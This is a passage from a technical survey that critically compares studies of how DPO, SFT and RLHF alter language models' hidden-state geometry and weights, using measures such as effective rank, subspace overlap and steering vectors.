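Later experiments confirmed that the weights barely change but disputed how the shift reduces toxicity. *Ablation is Not Enough to Emulate DPO* (2024) attributed only 31.8% of the reduction to the toxic neurons becoming less active. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, extended the test to four models, using the same training pairs as the first study. (Andrew Lee, who led that study, is also an author of this one.)

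One study used activation patching, which copies chosen activations from one model into another to isolate their effect. In each pretrained model, it set the 256 most toxic neurons to their average activations after DPO and left the rest of the network alone. This reproduced 24% of DPO's toxicity reduction in GPT-2 Medium, 17% in Mistral-7B, and about 3% in both Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B.

Most of the reduction came from small changes across the whole network. Between 52% and 58% of neurons contributed less to the toxic direction after DPO, and the others contributed more, so the overall shift was the net effect of many opposing changes. The neurons that reduced toxicity form four groups, based on whether their value vectors point towards or away from toxicity and whether their activations were positive or negative before DPO. Activations fell in the neurons whose value vectors point towards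 toxicity and rose in those whose value vectors point away from it.

The table shows average toxicity scores. For the fourth column, the researchers subtracted a multiple of the probe's direction from the pretrained model's final hidden states. The last two columns show the effect of patching.

| Model | Before DPO | After DPO | One vector subtracted | 256 toxic neurons patched | All four groups patched |
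|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.310 | 0.465 | 0.139 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.335 | 0.488 | 0.278 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.260 | 0.482 | 0.260 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.350 | 0.455 | 0.138 |

Subtracting a single fixed vector achieved between 50% and 94% of DPO's reduction in toxicity, so much of the effect doesn't require changes tailored to the prompt. The patching results also support this, because each neuron received one average activation for all prompts. Patching all four groups still achieved at least 85% of DPO's reduction, and in two models it reduced toxicity more than DPO did. This is less surprising given that the researchers had selected these neurons for reducing toxicity and left out those that counteracted the reduction.

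The researchers also gave each model sentences from Wikipedia to continue and measured how many words its continuation shared with the original. DPO left this overlap almost unchanged, but patching all four groups with fixed activations reduced it in every model. Activations that vary with the prompt evidently matter for writing a sensible continuation, even if a constant shift is enough to avoid swearing.

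Even toxicity may be too varied for one direction to capture. When Yang and colleagues replaced the probe with three directions in GPT-2 Medium, many neurons pointed towards toxicity along one direction and away from it along another, so the neurons no longer divided cleanly into four groups.

### The case for a single steering vector

Raina and colleagues extended the idea to general preference data in December 2025. They trained Llama-2-7B with DPO on OASST1, a public collection of conversations with ranked replies, and on Anthropic's helpful and harmless data. For each held-out prompt, they took the final-layer hidden state before and after training and subtracted one from the other to get the prompt's displacement. The average of these displacements was their candidate steering vector:

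$$v^\star=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(h^{(i)}_{\mathrm{DPO}}-h^{(i)}_{0}\big)$$

They then compared each prompt's displacement with this average. The cosine similarities peaked between 0.92 and 0.96, so most hidden states had moved in nearly the same direction.

A second test applied singular value decomposition to the displacements. This method finds the main directions in a set of vectors and gives each a singular value, which measures how much that direction contributes. The second singular value was typically less than a tenth of the first, and the leading direction was close to $v^\star$. One direction also dominated the change in the upper layers. The spectral entropy of the hidden states, from which effective rank is calculated, fell sharply from about layer 22 of 32, which indicates that the DPO model was using fewer directions there.

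Moving the pretrained model's hidden states along a preference direction also improved its alignment scores and reduced toxicity, up to a moderate distance. Beyond that, the responses drifted away from the prompt. Raina and colleagues could largely reverse the shift after training.

These results are good evidence of a large common component, but weaker evidence that nothing else changed. A cosine of 0.94 means that about 88% of a displacement's squared length lies along the average direction and 12% lies elsewhere. If the displacements have similar lengths, and no other direction has a singular value above a tenth of the first, that 12% must be spread over at least a dozen directions. It could include most of what DPO does differently from one prompt to the next.

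The decomposition makes the differences between prompts look small because Raina and colleagues didn't subtract the average displacement first. Suppose four prompts have displacements (10, 1), (10, −1), (10, 0.5) and (10, −0.5). The second singular value is about 8% of the first, so the change appears to be in one direction. Subtracting the average, (10, 0), leaves only the second coordinate, which contains every difference between the prompts. If that coordinate determined whether the model answered "yes" or "no", the decomposition would make the most important change look like a remainder.

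A large common shift can have no effect on the model's output. If every token's output vector has the same component along some direction, moving the final hidden state along that direction raises every score equally and leaves the probabilities unchanged. The steering experiment makes it unlikely that the whole shift was of this kind, but it can't show how much of DPO's effect comes from the smaller components. The paper also uses the symbol $v^\star$ for the average displacement in the cosine measurements and for a difference between output vectors in the derivation, without reporting how closely the two agree.

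That derivation covers a single token, and the measurements don't extend it to whole responses. Raina and colleagues took one hidden state per prompt, just before the model starts answering. A common shift is most likely at this point, because many preferred responses may open in a similar way. Hidden states later in the answer, such as the one used to predict the hundredth word, could move quite differently.

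The lack of an SFT control is a more serious problem. The study compares a pretrained base model with a DPO model, and learning to answer a user instead of continuing the text could by itself shift hidden states in a common direction. Training the same base model on the preferred responses alone would show how much of the shift is due to DPO's contrast between responses. Without that control, cosines of 0.92 to 0.96 might be typical of any training that turns a base model into an assistant.

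The choice of $\beta$ may also matter. Raina and colleagues set it to 1, ten times the default in the original DPO experiments. A higher $\beta$ leaves less pressure to move far from the reference model, and a small shift may look more uniform than a large one.

### Behaviour without belief?

Raina and colleagues conclude from this geometry that DPO teaches a model how to behave and not what to believe, but none of their experiments measures belief. They list TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, among their metrics but report no scores for it. They also don't check whether the model answers consistently when a question is reworded, or whether probes for truth give different results after training.

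A change in one direction can be as simple as any other steering vector without being shallow, though their argument assumes otherwise. A linear probe finds a property by finding a direction, and Laubrock's probes classified negated statements as true or false almost perfectly this way. If later computation uses such a direction, moving a hidden state along it could change which statements the model treats as true, and so change the substance of its answers.

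The size of a shift can also carry information that its direction does not. Raina and colleagues approximate the change for a prompt $x$ as $\alpha(x)\,v^\star$, with a different multiplier for each prompt. A model might shift strongly towards refusal when asked how to poison a neighbour, and hardly at all when asked how to poison a rat. Its shifts would all lie along one line, but the model would have to distinguish the two requests for the sizes to differ. The cosine does not measure this difference because it ignores length.

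The toxicity experiments support a narrower version of the claim more firmly. Lee and colleagues showed that DPO barely changed the weights that produce toxic language, so in that case the model had learned to avoid a behaviour without losing the ability to produce it. But being able to produce toxic language is not much like holding a belief, and the model they studied, GPT-2 Medium, has few opinions worth testing.

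### Middle layers or late layers?

If DPO adds a common shift, measurements of hidden states can mislead about where in the network it arises, because the residual stream adds up the changes from every layer. If each of 32 layers adds the same small shift, the total displacement is largest at the end, even though every layer contributed equally. The late change that Raina and colleagues saw is therefore compatible with the many small changes that Lee and colleagues traced through earlier layers. Yang and colleagues also found the strongest reduction in toxicity in later layers, but noted that this may be partly because their probe came from the final layer.

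Activation patching can give more direct evidence about causes. In *Alignment Is Localized*, Chaudhury (2025) copied hidden states one layer at a time from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct into its base model, to test whether this made the base model favour the preferred response in 80 pairs from an Anthropic dataset. The effect was concentrated around layer 8 of 16, and copying states from the base model into the tuned one had little effect. At layer 9, the four largest components of the tuned hidden states had about the same effect as the full states.

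The weak effect in late layers is puzzling, because copying the tuned model's complete hidden states at the last layer into the base model should reproduce nearly the whole difference between their outputs. If this does little, either the two models hardly differ in how strongly they favour the preferred responses, or the patch covers only part of the hidden states. In the first case, the large effect in the middle layers would come from mixing two models and would not show where the preference is stored.

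Another doubt comes from Chaudhury's supporting regression, which was used to find the layers where the distance between the models' hidden states predicted the gain from patching. Only layer 8 had a nonzero coefficient, and it was negative, so larger differences at that layer went with smaller gains. The study also can't isolate the effect of DPO, because its comparison with the base model includes all the training in between. The tuned model is labelled "DPO" in some figures but is described in the text as the product of supervised fine-tuning.

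In *SPINAL*, Das, Saha and colleagues (2026) place the change in late layers, typically 21 to 30. They studied models from five families (Phi-2, Gemma, Llama 3, DeepSeek and Qwen) and took two main measurements at each layer. For the first, they applied the output matrix to each layer's hidden states, as if that layer were the last, and measured how much the predicted next-token distribution changed from one layer to the next. In the DPO models it changed less over the final layers, so the prediction had settled earlier.

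The second measurement describes how quickly the singular values of a layer's hidden states decline. Das and colleagues fit the $k$-th singular value as

$$\sigma_k\approx C\,k^{-1/\alpha}$$

and report that $\alpha$ rises in late layers after DPO. They interpret the rise as hidden states concentrating in fewer directions. The formula implies the opposite. With $\alpha=1$, the tenth singular value is a tenth of the first, but with $\alpha=2$ it is almost a third, so a higher $\alpha$ means a more even spread. The paper's abstract defines $\alpha$ differently, as the rate of decline itself, and under that definition the interpretation would be right. Since the detailed instructions use the first definition, it is unclear whether late layers came to use fewer directions or more.

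*SPINAL* includes a comparison that Raina and colleagues lack. For Phi-2, Das and colleagues also tested a version trained by reward modelling without DPO and one fine-tuned uniformly across all layers. Their combined measure of change in the last ten layers was 0.184 for the DPO model, 0.063 for the reward-modelling version and 0.077 for the uniformly fine-tuned one. This suggests that DPO has an effect of its own, but Das and colleagues give little detail about how the alternatives were trained, and the measure includes the ambiguous $\alpha$. In a third test, randomising the top layers lowered the measure to 0.051, which is unsurprising because the measure covers those layers.

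The researchers also found that the last ten of the 30 layers accounted for 56% to 64% of the training gradient in the five DPO models, compared with the third expected if all layers shared it equally. This is more direct evidence that training acted most strongly on late layers, but there are no SFT figures for comparison, so the pattern may not be specific to DPO.

The combined measure counts only the last ten layers, so by itself it can't show that they changed more than earlier ones. A separate comparison across all layers of Llama 3.2 3B found the largest change late in the network, but it compared the base model with the Instruct version and so has the same problem as Chaudhury's. The paper's overall scores also don't match its formula. For Phi-2, the published components and weights give about 0.44, but the printed score is 0.779. Das and colleagues describe their results as correlational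 and do not claim that late layers cause the change in behaviour. Their agreement with Raina and colleagues is not fully independent, since the two papers have three authors in common.

*GRAFT* (2026) uses a better baseline by comparing four instruction-tuned models with versions that went on to preference training, which excludes changes from turning a base model into an assistant. The largest change was at layer 14, layer 20 or layers 29 to 30, depending on the architecture, so it was not consistently in the middle or at the end of the network. On one geometric measure, the change was 20 to 46 times larger for value-related concepts than for factual ones. Adding the same vector to every hidden state would not produce this difference, but shifting them in the same direction by a different amount for each prompt might.

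## How does the geometry of representations change from checkpoint to checkpoint?

Comparing a model before and after DPO shows only the net change. A series of checkpoints also shows when the change happened and how DPO compares with the training stages around it. To track thousands of hidden states across checkpoints, researchers summarise them with a few numbers. Effective rank estimates how many directions the hidden states vary along, and subspace overlap measures how much those directions overlap between two checkpoints. Effective rank can stay the same even when the directions change completely, so both measures are needed.

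### Effective rank

To calculate the effective rank, a researcher runs a set of texts through a checkpoint, takes one hidden state from each and subtracts their average. The next step is to find the direction in which the remaining vectors vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variance, and so on. If $p_i$ is the $i$-th direction's share of the total variance, then

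$$\mathrm{RankMe}=\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i\Big)$$

The expression in brackets is the entropy of the shares. If four directions each have 25% of the variance, the effective rank is 4. If one has 70% and the others have 10% each, it is about 2.6. If the shares are 97%, 1%, 1% and 1%, it is about 1.2. The ordinary rank would be 4 in all three cases, because it counts every direction that has any variance.

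Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, calculated the effective rank from the final-layer hidden state of each text's last token. They began with pretraining checkpoints of the OLMo 2 and Pythia models. The effective rank collapsed in the first steps, grew two- to threefold, then shrank again, while the training loss fell almost steadily, so a higher effective rank doesn't mean a better model. On TriviaQA, a factual question test, most of the improvement came while the rank was shrinking.

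They also tested whether the directions with the most variance are the ones a model needs. OLMo-2-7B correctly answered 97.0% of the multiple-choice science questions in the SciQ test. It still scored 96.6% without its ten highest-variance directions, but only 15.5% when it kept just those ten, which is below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. This also suggests that the small components of DPO's shift may matter.

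### Rank through SFT, DPO and RLVR

Li and colleagues studied the later stages in Tülu 3.1 8B, a model built from Llama 3.1 8B through SFT, DPO and RLVR. They reran the SFT and DPO stages with the published settings to obtain intermediate checkpoints. The effective rank rose steadily through both SFT and DPO, then fell steadily through RLVR.

A second measure, the rate at which variance declines from one direction to the next, agreed with the first. It fell during SFT and DPO, as variance became more evenly spread, and rose during RLVR. *SPINAL* found that $\alpha$ rose in late layers after DPO, but it is unclear whether a higher $\alpha$ there means a more even spread or a steeper decline. The two studies agree only if it means a more even spread.

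To explain the rise during DPO, Li and colleagues point to the form of the loss. Write $\hat r_w$ and $\hat r_l$ for the log-ratios of the preferred and rejected responses, each multiplied by $\beta$. The logistic function of their difference is then

$$\sigma(\hat r_w-\hat r_l)=\frac{e^{\hat r_w}}{e^{\hat r_w}+e^{\hat r_l}}$$

This is the probability of picking the right item from a set of two. Contrastive learning uses the same form, so DPO would be a contrastive method with a single wrong item. SimCLR, a contrastive method for images, trains a network to recognise two altered copies of the same photograph among copies of other photographs. Earlier work on such methods found that representations spread over more directions as the network learned more features that tell the images apart.

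The algebra linking DPO to SimCLR is exact, but it explains the rise in effective rank only by analogy. SimCLR's loss compares the networks' output vectors directly and so acts on how they are arranged, whereas DPO's compares the log-probabilities of whole responses. A model can widen the margin between preferred and rejected responses without spreading out its hidden states. Effective rank also rises during SFT, which has no rejected responses, so contrast between responses is evidently not necessary for the rise. A useful control would start from the same SFT checkpoint and continue training on the preferred responses alone.

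Li and colleagues describe their findings as "primarily correlational", and the evidence linking geometry to behaviour is weakest for DPO. They associate a rising rank with a closer fit to the training data and less robustness to other data. They tested this by applying SFT, but not DPO, to OLMo-2-1B checkpoints from different points in pretraining. After fine-tuning, checkpoints with more pretraining were better at predicting held-out responses from the fine-tuning dataset but worse at predicting responses from another dataset.

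They do have behavioural evidence for RLVR. On problems from a mathematics competition, the model after 2,400 steps of RLVR solved more than the DPO checkpoint when each had 16 attempts per problem. With 256 attempts the DPO checkpoint solved more, so RLVR had apparently narrowed the range of solutions that the model tried. (RLVR takes its reward from an answer checker, so the fall in rank may not carry over to RLHF with a reward model.)

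### What would a shared offset do to the rank?

Effective rank also gives a way to test the idea that DPO moves every hidden state by the same amount in the same direction. Suppose training adds a constant vector $c$ to every hidden state $h_i$. Their average $\bar h$ then moves by $c$ as well, so the offset disappears when the average is subtracted:

$$(h_i+c)-(\bar h+c)=h_i-\bar h$$

Adding the same offset to every final hidden state doesn't change the variance in any direction, so it doesn't change the effective rank. The rise in effective rank in Tülu 3.1 therefore can't come from a shared offset alone. DPO must also have changed how the states differ from one another.

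Subtracting the average is essential here because an offset shared by all the states would otherwise count as a dominant direction. For example, the four states (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) have an effective rank of 2. Adding (10, 0) to each leaves it at 2, but without the subtraction it would drop to about 1.03. If Raina and colleagues, who argued for a single steering vector, didn't subtract the average, this might help explain why they saw spectral entropy fall in the upper layers after DPO.

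The argument does not rule out a looser version of the steering account, in which training shifts every state along the same line but by an amount that depends on the prompt. Such shifts change the variance along that line. If the states did not vary in that direction before, the effective rank can rise by at most 1, however large the shifts are. But if the states already varied mostly along that line and the shifts cancel most of that variance, the effective rank can rise by more. In the example with shares of 97%, 1%, 1% and 1%, reducing the first direction's variance to the level of the others would raise the effective rank from 1.2 to 4.

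The result also applies only at the layer where the offset is constant. Later layers respond to an offset differently in different contexts, so a uniform shift at layer 10 may be quite uneven by layer 32. Training could therefore raise the effective rank at the final layer even if it only added one vector at layer 10.

### Does DPO make representations redundant?

Yang, Jia and colleagues (2025) argue in *Weights-Rotated Preference Optimization for Large Language Models* that DPO makes a model's representations redundant, and that this redundancy leads to overlong answers, repetition and forgotten knowledge. This appears to contradict the Tülu result, because redundant representations should have a lower effective rank, not a higher one.

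Their measurements, however, concern weights and not hidden states. Each neuron in a layer has a vector of weights, which they scale to length 1 and write as $\hat w_i$. They then add up the reciprocals of the distances between these vectors, a quantity called hyperspherical energy:

$$\mathrm{HE}=\sum_{i\neq j}\frac{1}{\|\hat w_i-\hat w_j\|}$$

Each term in the sum is about 0.7 for two vectors at right angles and about 5.7 for two vectors 10 degrees apart. A high energy therefore means that many neurons have similar weight vectors. In the query and value weights of the first two layers, SFT lowered the energy and DPO raised it. The rise was larger with a smaller $\beta$, which lets the model move further from its reference.

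Both findings could be correct, because the redundancy of hidden states depends on the inputs as well as on how similar the weight vectors are. For example, the weight vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) are at right angles, but two neurons with these weights always give identical outputs if every input has two equal coordinates. Similar we ​​​​​​ight vectors don't necessarily produce redundant hidden states either. Results from the first two layers are also weak evidence about the last one, where Li and colleagues measured the rank.

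The claim that this redundancy causes DPO's bad habits is harder to support. To test it, Yang, Jia and colleagues designed a training method that rotates all of a matrix's weight vectors together and rescales each one. This preserves the angles between them, so the hyperspherical energy cannot change. They compared it with ordinary DPO and with two other restricted methods, LoRA and DoRA, which learn a small correction to the weights and don't preserve the angles. The table shows results for Mistral-7B on AlpacaEval 2, where an AI judge compares a model's answers with GPT-4's. The win rates are adjusted for answer length.

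| Training | Preserves angles | Average answer length | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | – | 790 | 2.5% |
| DPO | No | 1,347 | 9.7% |
| DPO with rotation | Yes | 1,042 | 11.4% |
| DPO with LoRA | No | 962 | 6.2% |
| DPO with DoRA | No | 967 | 10.0% |

Rotation produced shorter answers than ordinary DPO and the highest win rate. But LoRA and DoRA shortened answers even more without preserving the angles, so restricting the update may be enough to shorten them. The evidence on forgetting is similar. On eight tests of commonsense knowledge, ordinary DPO lowered Llama-3-8B's average from 85.0% to 83.8%, while LoRA left it at 85.0% and rotation raised it to 85.4%.

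The same experiments found that DPO made the models' writing significantly less diverse. Text can become less diverse even as the effective rank rises, because effective rank measures how a model's hidden states differ across texts that the researcher supplies, while diversity measures how much the model's own responses differ. The two studies used different models, so they don't show both changes in one training run.

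### Overlap with the base model

Effective rank can't detect a model that replaces one set of directions with another of the same size. Subspace overlap can. Let the columns of $U_a$ and $U_b$ each be $r$ unit vectors at right angles to one another, spanning the two subspaces. Their overlap is

$$S=\frac{1}{r}\,\|U_a^{\top}U_b\|_F^2$$

where the squared norm adds up the squares of all the matrix entries. To interpret $S$, line up the two sets of directions as closely as possible, take the cosine of the angle between each pair, and average the squares. Identical subspaces score 1 and perpendicular ones score 0. The floor and a wall of a room score 0.5, because they share the line where they meet and are otherwise at right angles. Random subspaces don't score 0 on average but $r/d$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions available.

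In *Rewriting or Reweighting?*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) used this measure to compare SFT and DPO on Llama-3.1-8B. They studied two unwanted behaviours, repetition and sycophancy (agreeing with what a user believes or prefers). For each, they trained a simple classifier to predict the behaviour from the activations of individual neurons, kept the neurons that counted towards it, and found the main directions in which those neurons' activations varied. The overlap therefore covers a small part of the network linked to one behaviour, rather than the hidden states as a whole. Amplifying activity in the corresponding directions increased repetition in all 23 models they tested, so that part does influence the output, at least for repetition.

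They trained separate versions of the same base model to show more or less of each behaviour. SFT trained the model to imitate examples, DPO trained it on pairs of responses, and a third set of runs applied DPO after SFT. The table shows each final checkpoint's overlap with the base model and the probability it gave to the unwanted behaviour.

| Aim of training | Overlap, SFT | Overlap, DPO | Overlap, SFT then DPO | Probability, SFT | Probability, DPO | Probability, SFT then DPO |
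|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More repetition | 0.693 | 0.960 | 0.598 | 0.968 | 0.918 | 0.967 |
| Less repetition | 0.711 | 0.920 | 0.604 | 0.920 | 0.885 | 0.596 |
| More sycophancy | 0.773 | 0.938 | 0.721 | 0.886 | 0.370 | 0.851 |
| Less sycophancy | 0.804 | 0.939 | 0.695 | 0.442 | 0.342 | 0.389 |

The mean overlap with the base model was 0.939 after DPO and 0.745 after SFT. Wang and colleagues conclude that SFT tends to rewrite the directions behind a behaviour, while DPO mostly changes how the model uses the existing ones, perhaps by activating them more often or letting them affect the output more strongly. DPO's overlap stayed high at the checkpoints in between, while SFT's dropped early, so DPO did not move away from the base model and then come back.

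"Rewrite" may overstate what SFT did. Wang and colleagues also measured how well the base model's directions separated examples of a behaviour from counterexamples at each checkpoint, compared with that checkpoint's own directions. After DPO, the base model's directions worked about as well as the checkpoint's own, and after SFT they achieved 81% to 97% of the separation.

When DPO followed SFT, overlap with the base model averaged about 0.65 and was lower than after SFT alone in all four cases. Models are usually trained in this order, so the high overlap found when DPO starts from the base model may not apply to most released models. These figures don't measure how far DPO moved the model from the SFT checkpoint. That requires comparing the SFT and DPO checkpoints directly, because two subspaces can be equally far from a third and still differ from each other.

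### DPO also changed the behaviour less

A training run that barely changes a model will preserve its geometry, whichever loss function it uses. Comparing the versions trained in opposite directions helps show whether SFT and DPO changed the behaviour by similar amounts. For sycophancy, the two SFT versions ended with probabilities of 0.886 and 0.442, a gap of 0.44, while the two DPO versions ended at 0.370 and 0.342, a gap of 0.03. SFT had about 15 times the effect on sycophancy, so its lower overlap is unsurprising.

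The DPO checkpoints strengthen this doubt. After six steps, the versions trained for more and for less sycophancy had the same overlap with the base (0.950) and the same probability of sycophancy (0.355), to three decimal places. Training had apparently not yet made them differ, so most of the distance from the base may come from measuring the subspace afresh at each checkpoint, or from a change common to both runs. By step 60 the overlap had fallen only to about 0.94. These DPO runs changed both the geometry and the behaviour very little.

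Repetition allows a fairer comparison because the two methods had effects of similar size. The base model's probability was about 0.91, and the gap between the versions trained to repeat and not to repeat was 0.05 for SFT and 0.03 for DPO. DPO still had much higher overlap than SFT. But neither method controlled repetition well. SFT meant to reduce repetition left the probability slightly above the base model's. When the DPO versions wrote text, the one trained to repeat itself had a repetition rate of 0.403, slightly lower than the 0.434 of the one trained not to.

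The SFT overlap of 0.693 for repetition is also impossible unless the comparison involved more neurons than the paper lists. The paper lists only 26 distinct neurons across all the checkpoints, and its published distances imply that the comparisons used between 22 and 25 directions. Two 24-dimensional subspaces of a 26-dimensional space must have an overlap of at least about 0.92. The DPO figures of 0.960 and 0.920 are exactly 24/25 and 23/25, the values that would result from replacing one or two of 25 directions. The overlap may therefore depend heavily on whether the classifier happened to select the same neurons at each checkpoint.

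The most informative run applied SFT and then DPO to reduce repetition. SFT alone left the probability at 0.920, and DPO then lowered it to 0.596, by far the largest change DPO made to either behaviour. The overlap with the base also fell, from 0.711 to 0.604, so the geometry did change when DPO changed behaviour substantially. A better test of the rewriting claim would compare SFT and DPO checkpoints with equal changes in behaviour. Supporting the paper's broader conclusion about "reward optimization" would also require testing other kinds of training, since all of the paper's runs under that name used DPO.

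### In which directions do the weights change?

A difference between SFT and DPO might also appear in the direction of the weight changes. Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning*, looked for one by comparing each change with the vectors that a weight matrix receives as input. Their main result concerns the query and key matrices, which determine how much attention each position pays to earlier ones. They took the 50 directions in which the inputs vary most and calculated

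$$\mathrm{RSF}=\frac{\|\Delta W\,\Pi\|_F^2\,/\,\|\Delta W\|_F^2}{50/d}$$

where $\Delta W$ is the weight change, $\Pi$ projects onto the 50 directions and $d$ is the number of dimensions. The numerator is the fraction of the squared change that lies in those directions, and the denominator is the fraction expected by chance. A value of 2 is thus twice the chance level, though in a model with 4,096 dimensions it still amounts to only 2.4% of the change.

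The study made 14 comparisons between base models and versions trained with SFT, DPO or a related method, covering seven base models from the Llama 3, OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral families. The average for the query and key matrices was 2.08, ranging from 1.22 to 3.14. For the matrices that write results back into the residual stream, the study compared the changes with the 50 directions that have the greatest direct effect on output token scores. The average for these matrices was only 1.10, so later training hardly favoured those directions.

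The reason lies in how a matrix's gradient is built. Let $a_t$ be the input at token $t$, and let $\delta_t$ describe how the loss responds to the matrix's output there. The gradient is

$$\nabla_W\mathcal{L}=\sum_t \delta_t\,a_t^{\top}$$

Every row of this matrix is a weighted sum of the inputs. The loss determines the weights, but it can't introduce a direction that the inputs don't contain. If the inputs are concentrated in a few directions, updates to the matrix will tend to be too, whether the loss comes from SFT, DPO or ordinary text.

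To test this, Ruscio and Thompson briefly trained Pythia-410M with SFT, then trained three branches from that point, one on ordinary text, one with SFT on preferred responses and one with DPO. Each branch ran for 128 steps with the same optimiser and batch size, and they repeated the experiment with three random seeds. The values for the query and key matrices were 6.91 for text, 3.52 for SFT and 3.74 for DPO. The model had shown the same pattern before any of this training, with a value of 3.30 for the last 15,000 steps of pretraining. They therefore attribute the pattern to the stage of training, not to the objective. The value for text is high partly because that branch trained on the dataset they used to find the input directions.

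Another test shuffled the inputs among tokens, pairing each $\delta_t$ with another token's $a_t$. The gradient's concentration went from 7.6 to 7.9 for both SFT and DPO, so it came from the inputs and not from how the loss paired its signals with them. The optimiser reduced the concentration to 3.1 in both branches by rescaling each weight's update separately. The direction of a weight change therefore depends partly on the choice of optimiser.

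In Pythia, more than 90% of the combined length of different tokens' gradient contributions cancelled, slightly more under DPO than under SFT. The contributions cancelled about equally inside and outside the leading input directions, so the gradient became shorter without turning away from those directions. DPO might have been expected to remove the input directions that two responses share, because it subtracts the gradient of one from that of the other.

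The Pythia experiment has a serious weakness as a comparison of SFT and DPO. After training, the DPO branch favoured the preferred response more than the model it started from did in only 46% to 55% of pairs, which is close to chance. The experiment shows that gradients from the DPO loss produce the pattern, but not that a successful DPO run would resemble SFT.

Released models, whose DPO stages were much longer, provide better evidence. The relevant change in these models is from the SFT checkpoint to the DPO checkpoint. The table gives the values for two model families.

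| Weight change | OLMo-2-7B | Tülu 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Base to SFT | 1.71 | 2.17 |
| Base to DPO | 1.70 | 2.18 |
| SFT to DPO | 2.67 | 2.08 |

In OLMo 2, the DPO step was considerably more concentrated than the SFT step. This difference almost disappears when the DPO model is compared with the base model, so that comparison can miss what DPO did. In Tülu 3, the DPO step was slightly less concentrated than the SFT step. The two families show no consistent difference between the methods, though two are too few to establish a general rule.

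Ruscio and Thompson provide some direct evidence about hidden states. They compared the leading input directions of base models with those of their tuned versions, using the same text for both. The average cosine between matching directions was 0.886 for Mistral-7B and 0.889 for Llama-3.2-3B, compared with about 0.1 expected for random subspaces. On the overlap scale, both models score at least 0.78. Most of the main directions therefore survived later training, but the comparison covers all changes after pretraining and can't isolate the effect of DPO.

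One model in the paper is an exception to the claim that the training stage matters more than the objective. E5-Mistral-7B is a version of Mistral-7B trained with a contrastive loss to produce vectors for text search. Its output-writing matrices changed in the directions that most affect token scores at 1.71 times the chance level, while the highest value among the 14 comparisons was 1.21. An objective applied after pretraining can therefore change the weights in a distinctive way. Three other models trained with contrastive losses didn't show this pattern, so the contrastive loss alone doesn't explain it.

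## Does RLHF with a reward model change a model differently?

DPO and RLHF start from the same objective and in theory produce the same model. In practice the results can differ, because DPO learns only from the responses in its dataset, while RLHF scores new responses that the model writes during training. The two methods also compute the reward from different parts of the network. It is less clear whether these differences affect the hidden states in distinct ways, because hardly any studies have applied both methods to the same starting model with the same preferences.

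### Responses outside the data

DPO and RLHF share an optimum only if the model can represent any distribution over responses, training reaches the best solution, and the preference data covers every response the model might write. The last condition never holds for real text.

*Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) notes that comparisons reveal only differences in reward between responses to the same prompt. The best model depends only on those differences, but the data provide none for a response that was never compared.

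Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, and the reference model gives them probabilities of 40%, 40% and 20%. The data compare only A with B, and imply that A should become three times as probable as B. DPO reaches its lowest loss at 60%, 20% and 20%, but it reaches the same loss at 3%, 1% and 96%, because C does not appear in the loss. This makes likelihood displacement possible.

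In RLHF, the reward model also scores C, although C was not in its training data, so the objective has a single best solution. If C scores the same as B, the best probabilities are about 67%, 22% and 11%. The KL penalty also covers C, because RLHF computes it over whatever the language model writes. But if the reward model wrongly gives C a high score, RLHF will make C more likely.

The better method should therefore depend on the data. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) derives a coverage theorem that predicts DPO will do better with diverse data and PPO when the model has to explore beyond the data. It also cites an earlier comparison by Ivison and colleagues, in which better preference data improved results by 8% and switching from DPO to PPO improved them by 2.5%.

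### Fixed pairs and fresh samples

RLHF uses new responses, but the reward model that scores them has usually learned from a fixed set of comparisons. DPO can also use new responses. In iterative DPO, developers repeatedly sample responses from the current model, label them and train on the new pairs. Whether training uses fixed or new data therefore depends more on the particular run than on the choice between RLHF and DPO.

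*How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) shows that the choice of responses to compare can greatly change the result if preferences don't follow the Bradley–Terry model, but need not matter if they do. The paper mainly analyses identity preference optimisation (IPO), a relative of DPO that doesn't assume Bradley–Terry preferences. With a uniform reference model, IPO ranks each response by its average win rate against the sampled responses.

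For example, suppose people prefer A to B 60% of the time, A to C 60% of the time and B to C 95% of the time. If the data contain all three equally often, B has an average win rate of about 62% and A has 57%, counting a response against itself as 50%. Training then favours B, although most people prefer A to B. If A and B each make up 45% of the samples and C makes up 10%, A leads B by 55.5% to 50%.

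Fresh sampling also has risks. Chen and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions on the preferences, sampling the better responses more often makes the trained model concentrate more heavily on them. If each round's model supplies the next round's data, the distribution can collapse onto a few responses or oscillate. A parallel analysis of DPO finds similar behaviour. RLHF does not avoid the problem by using a reward model, because a reward model trained on skewed comparisons has the same weakness.

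### A reward from tokens or from hidden states

RLHF uses an explicit reward model, which computes a score from the hidden state at the end of a response:

$$r_{\mathrm{explicit}}(x,y)=\langle u,\;h_{x,y}\rangle$$

where $u$ is a learned vector. DPO instead trains the language model as an implicit reward model, whose score is $\beta$ times the response's log-ratio against the reference model. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trained both kinds on the same pairs, from the same language models and with the same loss. (Noam Razin also led the study that named likelihood displacement.)

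To see how the two generalise, they worked out how one training step on a pair changes the reward of some other response, treating the hidden states as fixed. For the explicit model, the change is proportional to

$$\langle h_{\mathrm{other}},\;h_w-h_l\rangle$$

The other response gains if its hidden state is closer to the preferred response's than to the rejected one's. Its wording matters only through its effect on that hidden state.

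For the implicit model, the change is a sum over pairs of positions, one from each response. Each term multiplies the inner product of two hidden states by a coefficient that depends on the tokens. Let $a$ be a token in the other response and $b$ one in the preferred response, and let $p$ and $q$ be the model's next-token distributions at those two positions. The coefficient is

$$\rho=\mathbb{1}[a=b]-q(a)-p(b)+\sum_v p(v)\,q(v)$$

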